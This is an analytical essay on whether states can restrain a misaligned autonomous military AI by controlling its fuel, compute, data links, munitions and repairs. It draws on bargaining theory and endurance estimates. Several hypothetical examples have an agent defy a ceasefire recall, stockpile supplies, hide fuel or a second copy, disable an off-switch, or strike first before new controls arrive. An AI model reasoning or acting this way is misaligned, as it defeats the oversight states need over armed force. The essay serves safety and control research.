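# Supply, Power, Computing and Data Links as a Restraint on Autonomous Military AI

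## What a military AI agent depends on

A military AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and that plans, commands or operates armed force. Like the rest of an army, it needs fuel or electricity, processors, radio or satellite links, ammunition, and somebody to replace the parts that wear out. For now people and their companies provide nearly all of this, so a state might be able to keep such an agent in check by threatening to stop supplying it if it stopped serving the state's purposes. It is not obvious whether the threat would work, or for how long.

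Suppose a navy puts an agent in charge of forty armed drones, some in the air and some at sea, with orders to keep enemy ships out of a strait. The government then signs a ceasefire and orders the force home. The agent keeps patrolling because its objective still counts ships kept out of the strait. It is now misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its state did not intend. But it relies on sailors on a supply ship to refuel its boats, a satellite network to carry its orders, and a depot ashore to supply its missiles. The state can stop all three, but that might only ensure that the drones eventually run out of fuel at sea, rather than bring them home.

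### How far militaries have gone by late 2026

The disobedience in that story is invented, but the United States is already buying software for the job. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator" (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). This software would turn a commander's spoken or written intent into orders for a whole fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The commander would state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, and the software would work out the rest. By November the Pentagon was reporting progress towards one operator directing a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), though it will publish results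 only when the contest ends.

Planning software is further along. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, gives figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting system. Image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Network, a set of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. But CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, describes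 the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

Other offices are building their own agents. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an intelligence security official welcomed this but conceded that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. Documents obtained by Biddle (2026) for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* show that the Army is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon wants it to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo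 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). That date could slip because a new command of this kind needs legislation.

Machines in the field still depend on people. Steckler finds that most drones in Ukraine are only as good as their pilots, and that every uncrewed system there still needs at least one pilot.

No military has reported an agent that pursued its own aims against orders, and researchers who worry about the possibility treat it as conjecture. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that the pressures of a long war could push a state to field poorly controlled AI and give it more power. They call this the most speculative of the three dangers they study and decline to quantify it.

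### The inputs and who supplies them

An input here is anything an agent must keep receiving to keep working. Military planners already think about the inputs of autonomous forces, but mostly as targets. *The Next Strategic Target*, a paper from the Israeli think tank JISS, lists data centres, chip plants, communications nodes, energy supplies and factories, and cites an Iranian strike on an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates. A state that wanted to restrain its own agent would restrict the agent's access to these same inputs.

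**Energy.** Small drones run on batteries, and Steckler notes that the United States relies on China for these and for rare earth minerals. Larger aircraft and boats burn ordinary fuel. The Defense Logistics Agency buys it from commercial refiners for the US armed forces, and service members and contractors pump it. Data centres use the public grid and keep backup generators. China could affect how many drones the United States builds next year, while the crew of a fuel ship can affect a boat's operations the same day.

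**Computing.** Drones that steer themselves often carry Nvidia's Jetson processors, along with many cheaper chips for flight control, sensors and radio. Steckler expects China to control the world market for the cheaper chips. Grey-market dealers have supplied Jetsons to Russia despite an export ban, and investigators have found them in Russian drones. Once delivered, a chip keeps working without its maker unless the maker has built in a chip licence, which expires if nobody renews it.

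Large planning models come from a handful of AI laboratories and run on servers, many of which belong to commercial cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded, so a single laboratory could not deny the Pentagon a model by refusing its terms.

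**Data links.** The US Navy relies heavily on one company, SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites connect the small uncrewed boats the Navy is testing. Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* reports that a global outage in August 2025 left two dozen of the boats drifting off California for almost an hour. The network had also struggled to control many vehicles at once in tests that April, according to a Navy safety report cited by Reuters. Silvus and Viasat supply other links.

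SpaceX has its own interests, and *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026) reports that the company argued during the war that the Pentagon should pay more for access. Governments can also act through the company. Ukraine lost some of its military satellite service in October 2026, and *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who said the order came from inside the White House.

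**Munitions.** A one-way attack drone is both vehicle and ammunition. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). By Steckler's figures, Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 a day, a rate that would use up the whole purchase in about a week. A force that fights this way needs constant resupply, and people still make most of the supply decisions and carry most of the supplies.

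Automation is starting to enter military supply chains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how AI decision aids could speed up ammunition resupply to US Army artillery and rocket units. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that the Army chose six vendors for self-driving front-line supply vehicles in August 2026. Neither project takes people out of the supply chain. Still, a state that intends to withhold ammunition from an AI agent should care whether a person or another AI system releases it.

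**Spare parts and repair.** A shipbuilder told Steckler that some electronic components for boat motors have only two or three suppliers in the world, often none of them American. Shipbuilders also compete with data-centre companies for the same Caterpillar engines. Military technicians and manufacturers' contractors do the repairs. Parts and repair are probably the hardest inputs for software to provide for itself. Self-sufficient AI, meaning machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour, does not exist.

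### Three kinds of system

How much each of these inputs matters depends on the type of machine the agent runs on. The navy's force in the strait would include all three types below.

| Input | Weapon with its model on board | Long-endurance uncrewed vehicle | Planning model in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Loaded before launch | Refuelling or recharging between patrols | Grid power, with generators in reserve |
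| Computing | One small processor | Processors on board, often with help from ashore | Many servers, running all the time |
| Data link | None after launch, if the model picks the target | For new orders, and often for steering | To its sources of information and to every unit it directs |
| Munitions | The weapon is the munition | Reloading by a crew, if armed | None itself, but its forces need them |
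| Parts and repair | Almost none, since it flies once | Regular servicing | Replacement servers, cooling and technicians |

On-board autonomy means that the weapon does its own sensing and deciding, with no link to an operator. A limited form of it is cheap and common. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a $300 terminal guidance module that lets a drone continue towards a target its pilot has already chosen if the link drops. Full autonomy is much rarer. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a New Scientist article in which a Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, described a trial about two years earlier. Drones lost contact with their operators on entering an area near Bakhmut, then searched for targets and attacked them unaided. Ukraine has not adopted the technique widely. Small processors are one reason to expect slow progress.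 According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. The quality of the model hardly affects whether cutting off supplies can restrain the weapon, however, because once it is in the air it needs nothing more that anyone could withhold.

A patrol boat or a large surveillance aircraft, by contrast, stays useful only if it keeps returning to people who refuel and repair it. It may also need a data link for ordinary steering, as the Navy's boats did.

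The planning model runs in a fixed building and needs constant power, so in one sense it is the easiest of the three to stop. But drones that already have their orders may go on carrying them out after the planner loses power. Cutting the drones' fuel instead leaves the planner running and able to look for other forces to direct. The model is also a file that can be copied, so shutting down one data centre may achieve little if a second has a copy.

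### Leverage and denial

A cut-off is a deliberate stop to one or more of an agent's inputs. It can serve two easily confused purposes. *Denial* makes the agent unable to act, whatever it chooses. *Leverage* is the ability to change the agent's choices by threatening a cut-off. Leverage requires a credible ability to deny, but a state can have that ability and still gain no leverage from it.

In the strait example, the navy has used leverage if the agent turns its boats around because it works out that the navy will stop the fuel. If the boats instead patrol until their tanks are empty and then drift, the navy has achieved denial. In that case, the dependence on fuel never restrained the agent's choices, and the supply threat did not prevent any shots it fired before the fuel ran out.

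The Navy's real boats off California are a clear example of denial, because nobody had threatened anything and the boats made no decision to stop. Other cases would be harder to classify. Many drones return to base when they lose their link because an engineer programmed them to, but a distant observer could mistake this for obedience under pressure. An agent able to change its drones' settings could remove that rule.

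Denial may be enough if the state only wants to end the shooting, but often it will want more. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A government that wanted its fleet home, intact and ready for the next crisis, has not achieved its goal if forty drones are adrift or on the seabed.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on endurance and substitution. *Endurance* is how long an agent can still act usefully after the cut-off, and it ranges from zero for a server without backup power to far longer for a well-stocked force. *Substitution* is the replacement of a withheld input with another source or technique. Russia, for example, has obtained processors through the grey market, and many drone crews in Ukraine began flying drones on long fibre-optic cables when jamming made radio unreliable.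 An agent with high endurance has time to look for substitutes, so the two tend to reinforce each other.

A state has leverage in the strict sense over a military AI agent only if the agent needs an input, the state controls that input, the agent knows this, and the agent values either continuing to operate or completing its task.

Withholding an input restrains a military AI agent only if the agent needs the input and the state controls it. A weapon already in flight no longer needs the input, and an agent with substitutes needs it less. The state's control is weaker than an organisation chart suggests, because the input often comes through a company such as SpaceX, or through a chain of suppliers that ends in a rival country. The state must also be able to cut off the agent without cutting off its other forces. A navy that can cut off its rogue drones only by switching off the satellite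 service for its whole fleet may hesitate to do so, and an agent could take that hesitation into account.

A software agent knows a fact if it uses that fact in its planning. An agent built to allocate targets might not represent where its fuel comes from, so a threat to its fuel supply would not affect its plans. It might also be wrong, believing that a depot is full when it is empty. Such errors can also help the state, since an agent that overestimates its government's control over it may give in to a bluff, at least until it tests one.

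An agent values its own operation or its job if it consistently favours plans in which it keeps running or the job gets done. This need not involve feelings. Most military agents would presumably value the job, and an agent can value staying in operation simply because the job requires it. But this does not guarantee that a threat to cut off its fuel will work. Suppose an agent guarding a strait is recalled. If obeying would leave the strait unguarded for good, and defying the recall would allow two more days of patrols before the fuel runs out, the agent does better by its own measure to defy it, even if the navy controls all the fuel in the region.

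## Bargaining theory: when dependence restrains

The agent in the strait defies its recall because obeying gives it nothing it values. If the navy could change what the agent stood to gain or lose, the agent might turn its boats around. Economists and political scientists have learned a good deal about when such threats succeed, although they had states in mind.

### Power from unequal dependence

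The classic account is the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade can make a country powerful by bringing in goods that strengthen its forces, such as oil and metals. Hirschman called this the supply effect. Trade can also give a country power over its trading partners, because any government can stop its own country's trade. He called this the influence effect. A threat to stop trading carries weight if the partner gains a lot from the trade and adjusting to its loss would be slow and painful.

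The threat also has to hurt the partner more than the country making it. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By the late 1930s Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than two percent of Germany's. Both gained from the trade, but only Germany could stop it with little trouble. Hirschman also noticed that trade creates groups in the dependent country who live off it and press their government to stay on good terms with the stronger partner.

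Much of this carries over to a state and its military agent. The damage a cut-off would do depends on how long the agent can operate without supplies and what it can substitute for them. However, the agent has no exporters to lobby it, while the state has officers who rely on the agent's plans and companies that earn money maintaining it. These groups would probably argue against a cut-off, which would restrain the state instead of the agent.

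Hirschman later thought the book had overstated the imbalance. *Beyond Asymmetry* (1978) points out that a large country has many partners and thinks about each only occasionally, whereas a small country thinks about its dependence all the time and works to escape it. An agent could have the same advantage. A planning model can check its fuel supply every minute, while a defence ministry might review the agent's supply arrangements once a year.

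### The bargaining model of war

Hirschman's account explains which side has more bargaining power, but not why two sides sometimes break with each other when both would lose by it. The political scientist James Fearon examined this puzzle for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed the answer in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would destroy a share *c* of the prize. A therefore expects *p*(1 − *c*) from war, and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). If the odds are even and war destroys 20 percent, each side expects 0.4, so any split that gives each more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

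In general, both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share lies between *p*(1 − *c*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The width of that range is *c*, so a more destructive war widens the range of acceptable deals. Even a weak side can get a deal. If A has only a 30 percent chance of winning and *c* is 0.2, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.44.

Disagreement about the odds can remove this range. If A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60 percent, A will hold out for 0.56 and B for 0.48, which add up to 1.04, more than the whole. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so talking may not resolve the disagreement.

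The other main cause is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Better information does not help, because two sides can agree exactly about their present and future strength and still fight.

### Goldstein's application to AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems with broadly human abilities. He assumes that their goals conflict with people's, that they can predict what others will do and plan around it, and that they are roughly as powerful as people. The last assumption limits the theory's scope, because people could control a much weaker AI, and a vastly stronger one would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

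Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree widely about who would win. AI companies measure their systems with test scores, which nobody knows how to convert into a chance of victory. There are no past wars between people and AI to learn from, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in new settings. Some officials may assume that machines will always obey, which amounts to putting their own chance of winning at 1, and it is hard to see how anyone could reach a bargain with them.

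This problem should affect supply threats less than it affects battles. A navy knows how much fuel it has issued and how fast its boats burn it, so it can estimate fairly well how long they can operate. It is harder to judge whether an agent could replace what is cut off. The agent might know of a depot that accepts forged orders, or of a second copy of itself, and it has a strong incentive to hide both.

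Goldstein also worries about escalation. Human wars sometimes stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a river, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching the other, and without a focal point neither can be sure what the other will do.

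Suppose the navy reduces the agent's fuel deliveries by a tenth as a warning. The agent cannot easily tell whether this is a limited penalty or the first day of a total cut-off, and if it expects a total cut-off, it should use its remaining fuel while it can. Publishing a schedule of penalties in advance might help. Goldstein mentions a similar idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that adversaries publish "price lists" for military actions.

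One objection is that neither humanity nor AI is a single player. Goldstein replies that AI systems would need only enough coordination to compete with a state, and that a conflict could be a civil war or a guerrilla campaign. For military agents, the objection applies mostly to the human side. One model directing one fleet is close to a single decision-maker, but the state that supplies it is a collection of ministries, commands and companies. An agent might get from a contractor what the ministry has refused.

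Other critics doubt that bargaining applies at all, since a dangerous AI might be more like a hurricane than a rival government. Goldstein's assumptions exclude such a system, which is fair when setting up a theory but doesn't remove the danger. Against such a system, the state would have to rely on denial. If AI improves quickly, it may also soon move outside the range the theory covers.

### A restraint condition

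A simple formula combines these ideas for a single agent, though it is only an illustration and nobody has measured its quantities. The agent can obey, which is worth *B* (the value of continued service), or pursue its own aim, which is worth *V* if it succeeds. The state cuts the agent off in time with probability *d*. An agent that is cut off can still achieve its aim using its stocks with probability *m*. If the agent fails, it loses *L*.

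Defiance succeeds if the cut-off comes too late, which has probability 1 − *d*, or if it comes in time but the stocks last, which has probability *dm*. It fails with probability *d*(1 − *m*). So the agent defies the state if

*V*(1 − *d* + *dm*) − *Ld*(1 − *m*) > *B*

Take *V* = 100, *L* = 50, *B* = 40 and *d* = 0.9. The result then depends on the agent's stocks:

| Chance of succeeding on stocks (*m*) | Value of defiance | Value of obedience | Agent's choice |
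|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −21.5 | 40 | Obeys |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 40 | Obeys |
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 40 | Obeys |
| 0.6 | 46 | 40 | Defies |
| 0.8 | 73 | 40 | Defies |

The agent switches at about *m* = 0.56. The state's readiness to cut supplies is the same in every row, so an agent can escape restraint just by accumulating fuel and ammunition.

Rearranging the formula shows that the agent obeys if the chance that defiance fails, *d*(1 − *m*), is at least (*V* − *B*)/(*V* + *L*), which is 40 percent with these numbers. An imperfect cut-off can be enough to meet this threshold. But if *m* is 0.8, even an instant and certain cut-off gives defiance only a 20 percent chance of failing, which is too low to make the agent obey.

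A navy could lower *m* by giving its boats enough fuel for one patrol instead of a month. But this would also make the fleet easier to defeat, since an enemy could sink the supply ship. Military planners normally want forces that can keep fighting when supplies stop, and that ability weakens a state's leverage over an agent.

The agent's choice depends on its own estimates of *d* and *m*. If the navy puts *m* at 0.1 but the agent knows of a hidden fuel store and puts it at 0.8, the agent will defy the navy when the navy expects it to obey. A short demonstration can convince the agent that the navy is able to cut its supplies, but the navy will not learn about the fuel store that way.

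*V* also simplifies real aims, since an agent like the one in the strait gains from every extra day of patrols. A cut-off that would ruin a month-long campaign might do little to deter a two-day one.

### Making obedience worth more

A state can also change *B*. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that punishment cannot deter an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down. The law treats AI systems as property, so a company may delete, retrain or replace them as it likes. If one system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the owner has good reason to switch, so the first system can expect to be replaced whether it behaves well or badly.

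An agent in this position gets −50 from obeying, the same as from failing, so under the restraint condition it defies the state unless failure is certain. If obeying is worth 0 instead, the state must make failure at least 67 percent likely, compared with 40 percent when *B* was 40. A ministry that announces an agent's retirement before securing its fuel and weapons gives up much of its leverage.

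Salib and Goldstein model the wider conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. Like Goldstein's war paper, the model assumes misaligned AI that reasons strategically and has moderate power. It also assumes that an attack aims to disempower the other side permanently and that striking first is an advantage.

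Their remedy is to give such AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could then enforce small exchanges, such as a vaccine design in return for some computing time, though not a promise not to overthrow humanity, because after a breach there might be no courts. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, so both have a reason to keep trading.

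People might have something to sell even to an AI that was better at everything. If it was short of processors, it might prefer to pay people to maintain its servers and keep its processors for more valuable work. This is comparative advantage, which is also why a busy lawyer might hire an accountant who does tax returns more slowly than the lawyer could. Such trade could keep the peace, but Salib and Goldstein admit that it might not if the AI was short of energy. People would then be competing with it for what it needed most, and it would do better to seize the power supply.

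The figure of 1,667 exchanges also deserves some scepticism. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives future gains less weight than present ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but the relationship may end before enough of them take place. If there is a fixed chance of that after each exchange, trade beats a successful surprise attack only when the agent can expect more than 1,667 exchanges on average. At one a day, that is over four and a half years. AI companies routinely retire old models, and an agent that expected an early replacement might never gain enough from trade to make peace the better choice. The payoffs are made up, so the exact period means little, but short service lives clearly weaken the argument.

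Even when trade benefits both sides, mutual attack remains a stable outcome because neither side wants to hold back while the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest granting the rights early, while doing so still requires a sacrifice and is therefore a convincing sign of good intentions.

Critics might object that property would let an AI buy the computing and weapons it needed to win a later war. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. They argue that penalties would work once an AI had property to lose. But a military agent has weapons from the start, and no government would let it sell its services to other customers, so the full set of rights does not suit it.

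In a more modest version, the state could promise to archive a model after retiring it, or give it some computing time for harmless purposes of its own. If this raised *B* from 40 to 70, the chance of failure needed to keep the agent obedient would fall from 40 percent to 20. The agent would have to want what the state was offering and believe the promise.

### The commitment problem

Promises become harder to believe when power is shifting. Suppose a state and its agent dispute control of a fleet worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. If they fought this year, the state would win with probability 0.9. By next year the agent will have larger stocks and a second source of repairs, and the state's chance will be only 0.5.

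If the state acts now, it can expect 90 − 15 = 75. If the state waits, the agent could expect 50 − 15 = 35 from a conflict next year and will accept no less in a settlement. That leaves the state at most 65, so it acts now. Together, the two sides lose 30 that a settlement would have saved. The agent could promise to settle for only 20 next year, and the state would accept if it could rely on that promise. But by then the agent will be strong enough to demand 35, and nothing will make it keep its promise.

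Peace is possible if the shift is smaller. If the state would still win with probability 0.7 next year, the agent could expect only 15 from a conflict, so the state could get as much as 85 by waiting. Peace is not certain, because the agent might bargain hard and leave the state with less.

| State's chance of winning next year | Value of acting now | Most it can get by waiting | Can peace hold? |
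|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 65 | No |
| 0.6 | 75 | 75 | Only just |
| 0.7 | 75 | 85 | Yes |

Peace fails in this example if the state's chance of winning drops by more than 30 percentage points, a threshold equal to the two sides' combined losses from conflict as a share of the prize. This is a simple case of Powell's argument that large, rapid shifts in power can cause wars between well-informed rivals. The example ignores what the state would gain from another year of the agent's service, which would be a reason to wait.

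Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large shifts in power with AI. Developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts continuously, so sudden jumps are the greater danger. An agent's dependence could also change suddenly. For example, a fleet that relies on sailors for fuel one month might have self-driving supply vehicles the next.

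In the example, the agent should be willing to make concessions in advance to avoid a conflict, because an immediate conflict would leave it with 10 − 15 = −5, while waiting gives it at least 35. It could offer to keep its stocks small, or accept an off-switch that kept the state's chance of winning at 0.7. Goldstein thinks such deals are unusually difficult, because an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute. In this case, though, the agent would still get at least 15 from the deal, rather than −5. Verification is probably the greater difficulty, because the state would need to know that the agent had not disabled the switch or hidden fuel elsewhere.

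Some historical evidence supports the theory. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from growing stronger. According to a 1999 review cited by Salib and Goldstein, about twice as many studies link trade with peace as link it with conflict. But trade did not prevent the war in 1914, even though Germany was Russia's largest trading partner. All of this evidence also comes from disputes between people.

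The same reasoning can lead an agent to strike first. Suppose the agent would win with probability 0.5 today, but the navy plans to require release codes for all its fuel next year, which would reduce the agent's chance to 0.1. Acting now is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to the agent. If it waits, the navy could expect 75 from a conflict, so the agent could get at most 25. It therefore has reason to act before the navy introduces the codes. If the new controls would reduce its chance only to 0.3, waiting could be worth up to 45, and it might accept them.

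Russia's Wagner mercenaries faced a similar choice in June 2023, and mutinied a week before a deadline to sign contracts with the defence ministry. A state that discovers its control over an agent is weak should therefore be careful about how it strengthens that control. Tightening it in small steps gives the agent less reason to strike first. So does keeping a large change secret, provided the agent cannot discover it, for example from purchase orders. Installing the controls before handing over any weapons is safer still.

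### When the state also needs the agent

So far a cut-off has done the state little harm unless it led to open conflict. But governments buy military agents because they are useful, and a state that relies on one for air defence would leave its cities unprotected by cutting it off.

Suppose the state would lose 60 by tolerating some act of defiance and 80 by going without the agent's protection. The state would then be better off tolerating the defiance, and an agent that understood this would put *d* close to zero. With low stocks (*m* = 0.1) and the other numbers as before, the agent obeys only if it thinks a timely cut-off is at least 44 percent likely. If the state kept human crews in reserve and could replace the agent at a loss of 30, its threat to cut the agent off would be believable again, so crews that look redundant in peacetime may give the state its leverage.

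Some defiance would still go unpunished. If a cut-off would do the state 80 units of harm, the state cannot credibly threaten one over anything less harmful. An agent could ignore minor orders, extend its patrols by a day or quietly favour its own priorities, as long as it never did anything bad enough to justify losing the air defences. Partial cut-offs would help, because the state could reduce one squadron's fuel without giving up its whole defence. Shutting down AI across a whole country would do far more harm, because civilian services would go down too.

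Mutual dependence makes open conflict less likely, but it can also give the agent more of what it wants. In the earlier example, the state's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If each side would now lose 40 by fighting instead of 15, fighting at once gives the state only 50, while waiting could give it as much as 90, so the shift in power no longer forces it to act. But the state is also in a weaker bargaining position. It could hold out for 75 this year when it stood to lose 15, and now it may have to accept as little as 50.

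The best input for a state to control is one that the agent badly needs and the rest of the country can do without, which is the same imbalance Hirschman described. On a larger scale, Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that could cripple production of the most advanced AI chips, which might hurt AI badly while doing only modest harm to people. For a single fleet, the navy could store the agent's fuel separately.

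### An agent with no stake in its own survival

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that whether continued operation becomes useful to an AI depends on the system and its constraints. A military agent might give no weight to what happens to it after a mission.

In the restraint condition, such an agent has *L* = 0. The state can still restrain it if obedience serves the agent's aim. Suppose the agent wants to protect a convoy route and can do so tomorrow if it stays in service. With *B* = 40, *d* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.1, defiance is worth 19, so it obeys. However, the chance that defiance fails must now be at least 60 percent, up from 40, because a failed attempt no longer deprives the agent of anything beyond the missed goal. An agent with a second copy running elsewhere may be in much the same position, since the copy can continue the job.

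The state loses its leverage if obedience is worth nothing to the agent either. With both *L* and *B* at zero, the agent defies the state whenever it has any chance of success. The agent in the strait is in this position after its recall.

The navy could have avoided this by building the agent so that obeying a recall counted as success. But that would change the agent's goals, and it would work even if the navy did not control the fuel.

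## Engineering estimates: how long an agent lasts when supplies stop

Whether the threat of a cut-off restrains an agent depends heavily on *m*, the agent's chance of succeeding with only the supplies it has in stock. That chance is high if the stocks outlast the job, and a rough estimate of how long they last needs only three numbers.

### The endurance formula

For one input,

endurance = stock / (use per day × (1 − share self-supplied))

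The self-supplied share is the fraction of daily use that the agent can get without the state, for example from solar panels. A stock that would last a force 30 days with no other source lasts 60 days if the force can supply half of its own needs, and 300 days if it can supply nine-tenths.

Small changes in the share matter most when it is already high. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds 30 days, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 300. If a ministry estimates the share at 0.9 when it is really 0.95, the force will last twenty months instead of the ten the ministry expects.

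A system lasts until the first input with no substitute runs out. If the patrol boats in the strait have fuel for 4 days, missiles for 20 and engines that run for 90 days between services, they last 4 days. With a month's fuel they would last 20, because the missiles would run out first. Endurance also depends on what the agent is trying to do. If it wants to close the strait, and merchant captains keep away from armed boats without knowing whether the launchers are empty, it can do so without firing, and the boats last until the fuel runs out.

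### Three systems

AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is a battery-powered attack drone that two soldiers can carry. The data sheet *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (AeroVironment, 2026) lists the newest version with one anti-armour warhead, an onboard Nvidia processor and a range of just over 60 km, or 100 km if a second operator further forward takes over the link. The drone can break off an attack and try again. AeroVironment gives its flight time as a little over 50 minutes, and if it hasn't hit anything by then, it runs out of power.

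A single drone's endurance therefore matters much less than the size of the stockpile. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. It puts production of first-person-view drones alone, which a pilot flies through a video feed, at 4.5 million a year, or 375,000 a month. If the factories stopped with one month's output in store, the drones would last about 57 days at 200,000 a month.

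Long-endurance vehicles can stay out for weeks. In 2022 the US Army flew the Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft built by Airbus, for 64 days before it came down in Arizona. Its panels charge batteries by day and the batteries keep it up at night, so its self-supplied share of energy is 1 and the formula puts no energy limit on its endurance. Other factors, such as worn batteries or bad weather, then limit how long it can fly. The Zephyr weighs about as much as a person and carries no weapons. Most battery-powered aircraft have far less endurance. *Don't believe in fairy tales* (Post, 2026) reports that the best fixed-wing drones at the front in Ukraine need recharging after about a day, and most after about three hours.

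An uncrewed ship can carry more, but its fuel limits how long it can run. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed the Sea Hunter to cover 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, which takes about 35 days. Engines may need maintenance sooner. The US defence act for 2021 required the propulsion systems of the Navy's planned large uncrewed ships to run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without maintenance. Engines that pass this test may run longer before they break, but the requirement is a reasonable guide to how long designers think a ship can go without mechanics.

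The first step for a planning model in a data centre is to work out how many chips it needs. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) estimates that four stand-ins for the largest commercial models need at least 8, 8, 16 and 32 of Nvidia's H200 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models). Serving many users at once or reading very long documents can double or triple the memory required, and a planner that follows hundreds of vehicles may do both.

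Nvidia rates an eight-GPU H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so four of them draw up to about 41 kilowatts, or roughly 53 if cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent. If the grid fails, batteries normally cover the few minutes until diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, asks for at least 12 hours of generator fuel on site, and many operators keep more. A site with only 12 hours of fuel needs tanker deliveries to keep running through a longer outage. *The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026) reports rolling blackouts of up to four days in the country.

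| | Battery attack drone | Uncrewed ship | Planning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Switchblade 600 Block 2 | Sea Hunter | Large model on 32 H200 GPUs |
| Running time on stored energy | 50 minutes | 35 days at 12 knots | Minutes on batteries, then 12 hours or more on generators |
| Power | Battery, mostly for the motor | Two diesel engines | About 53 kW with cooling |
| Munitions | One warhead | None | None of its own |
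| Maintenance | None after launch | Engine service after about 30 days | A failed chip every few months |
| First input to run out | Battery | Engine upkeep, closely followed by fuel | Generator fuel |
| Endurance | 50 minutes, or one strike | About a month | About 12 hours |

The 12-hour figure is for generators that power the whole building. A single copy of the model would need only a small fraction of that power. At 53 kilowatts, it would use about 360 litres of diesel a day from a generator of the right size, so one 30,000-litre road tanker could keep it running for nearly three months. To shut it down, the state would have to stop every fuel delivery, however small, or send someone in to switch off the servers.

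### How fast chips fail

A state that cannot get into the building might refuse to sell the agent new processors. The effect depends on how quickly the old ones fail, and published estimates of this differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they measure different things.

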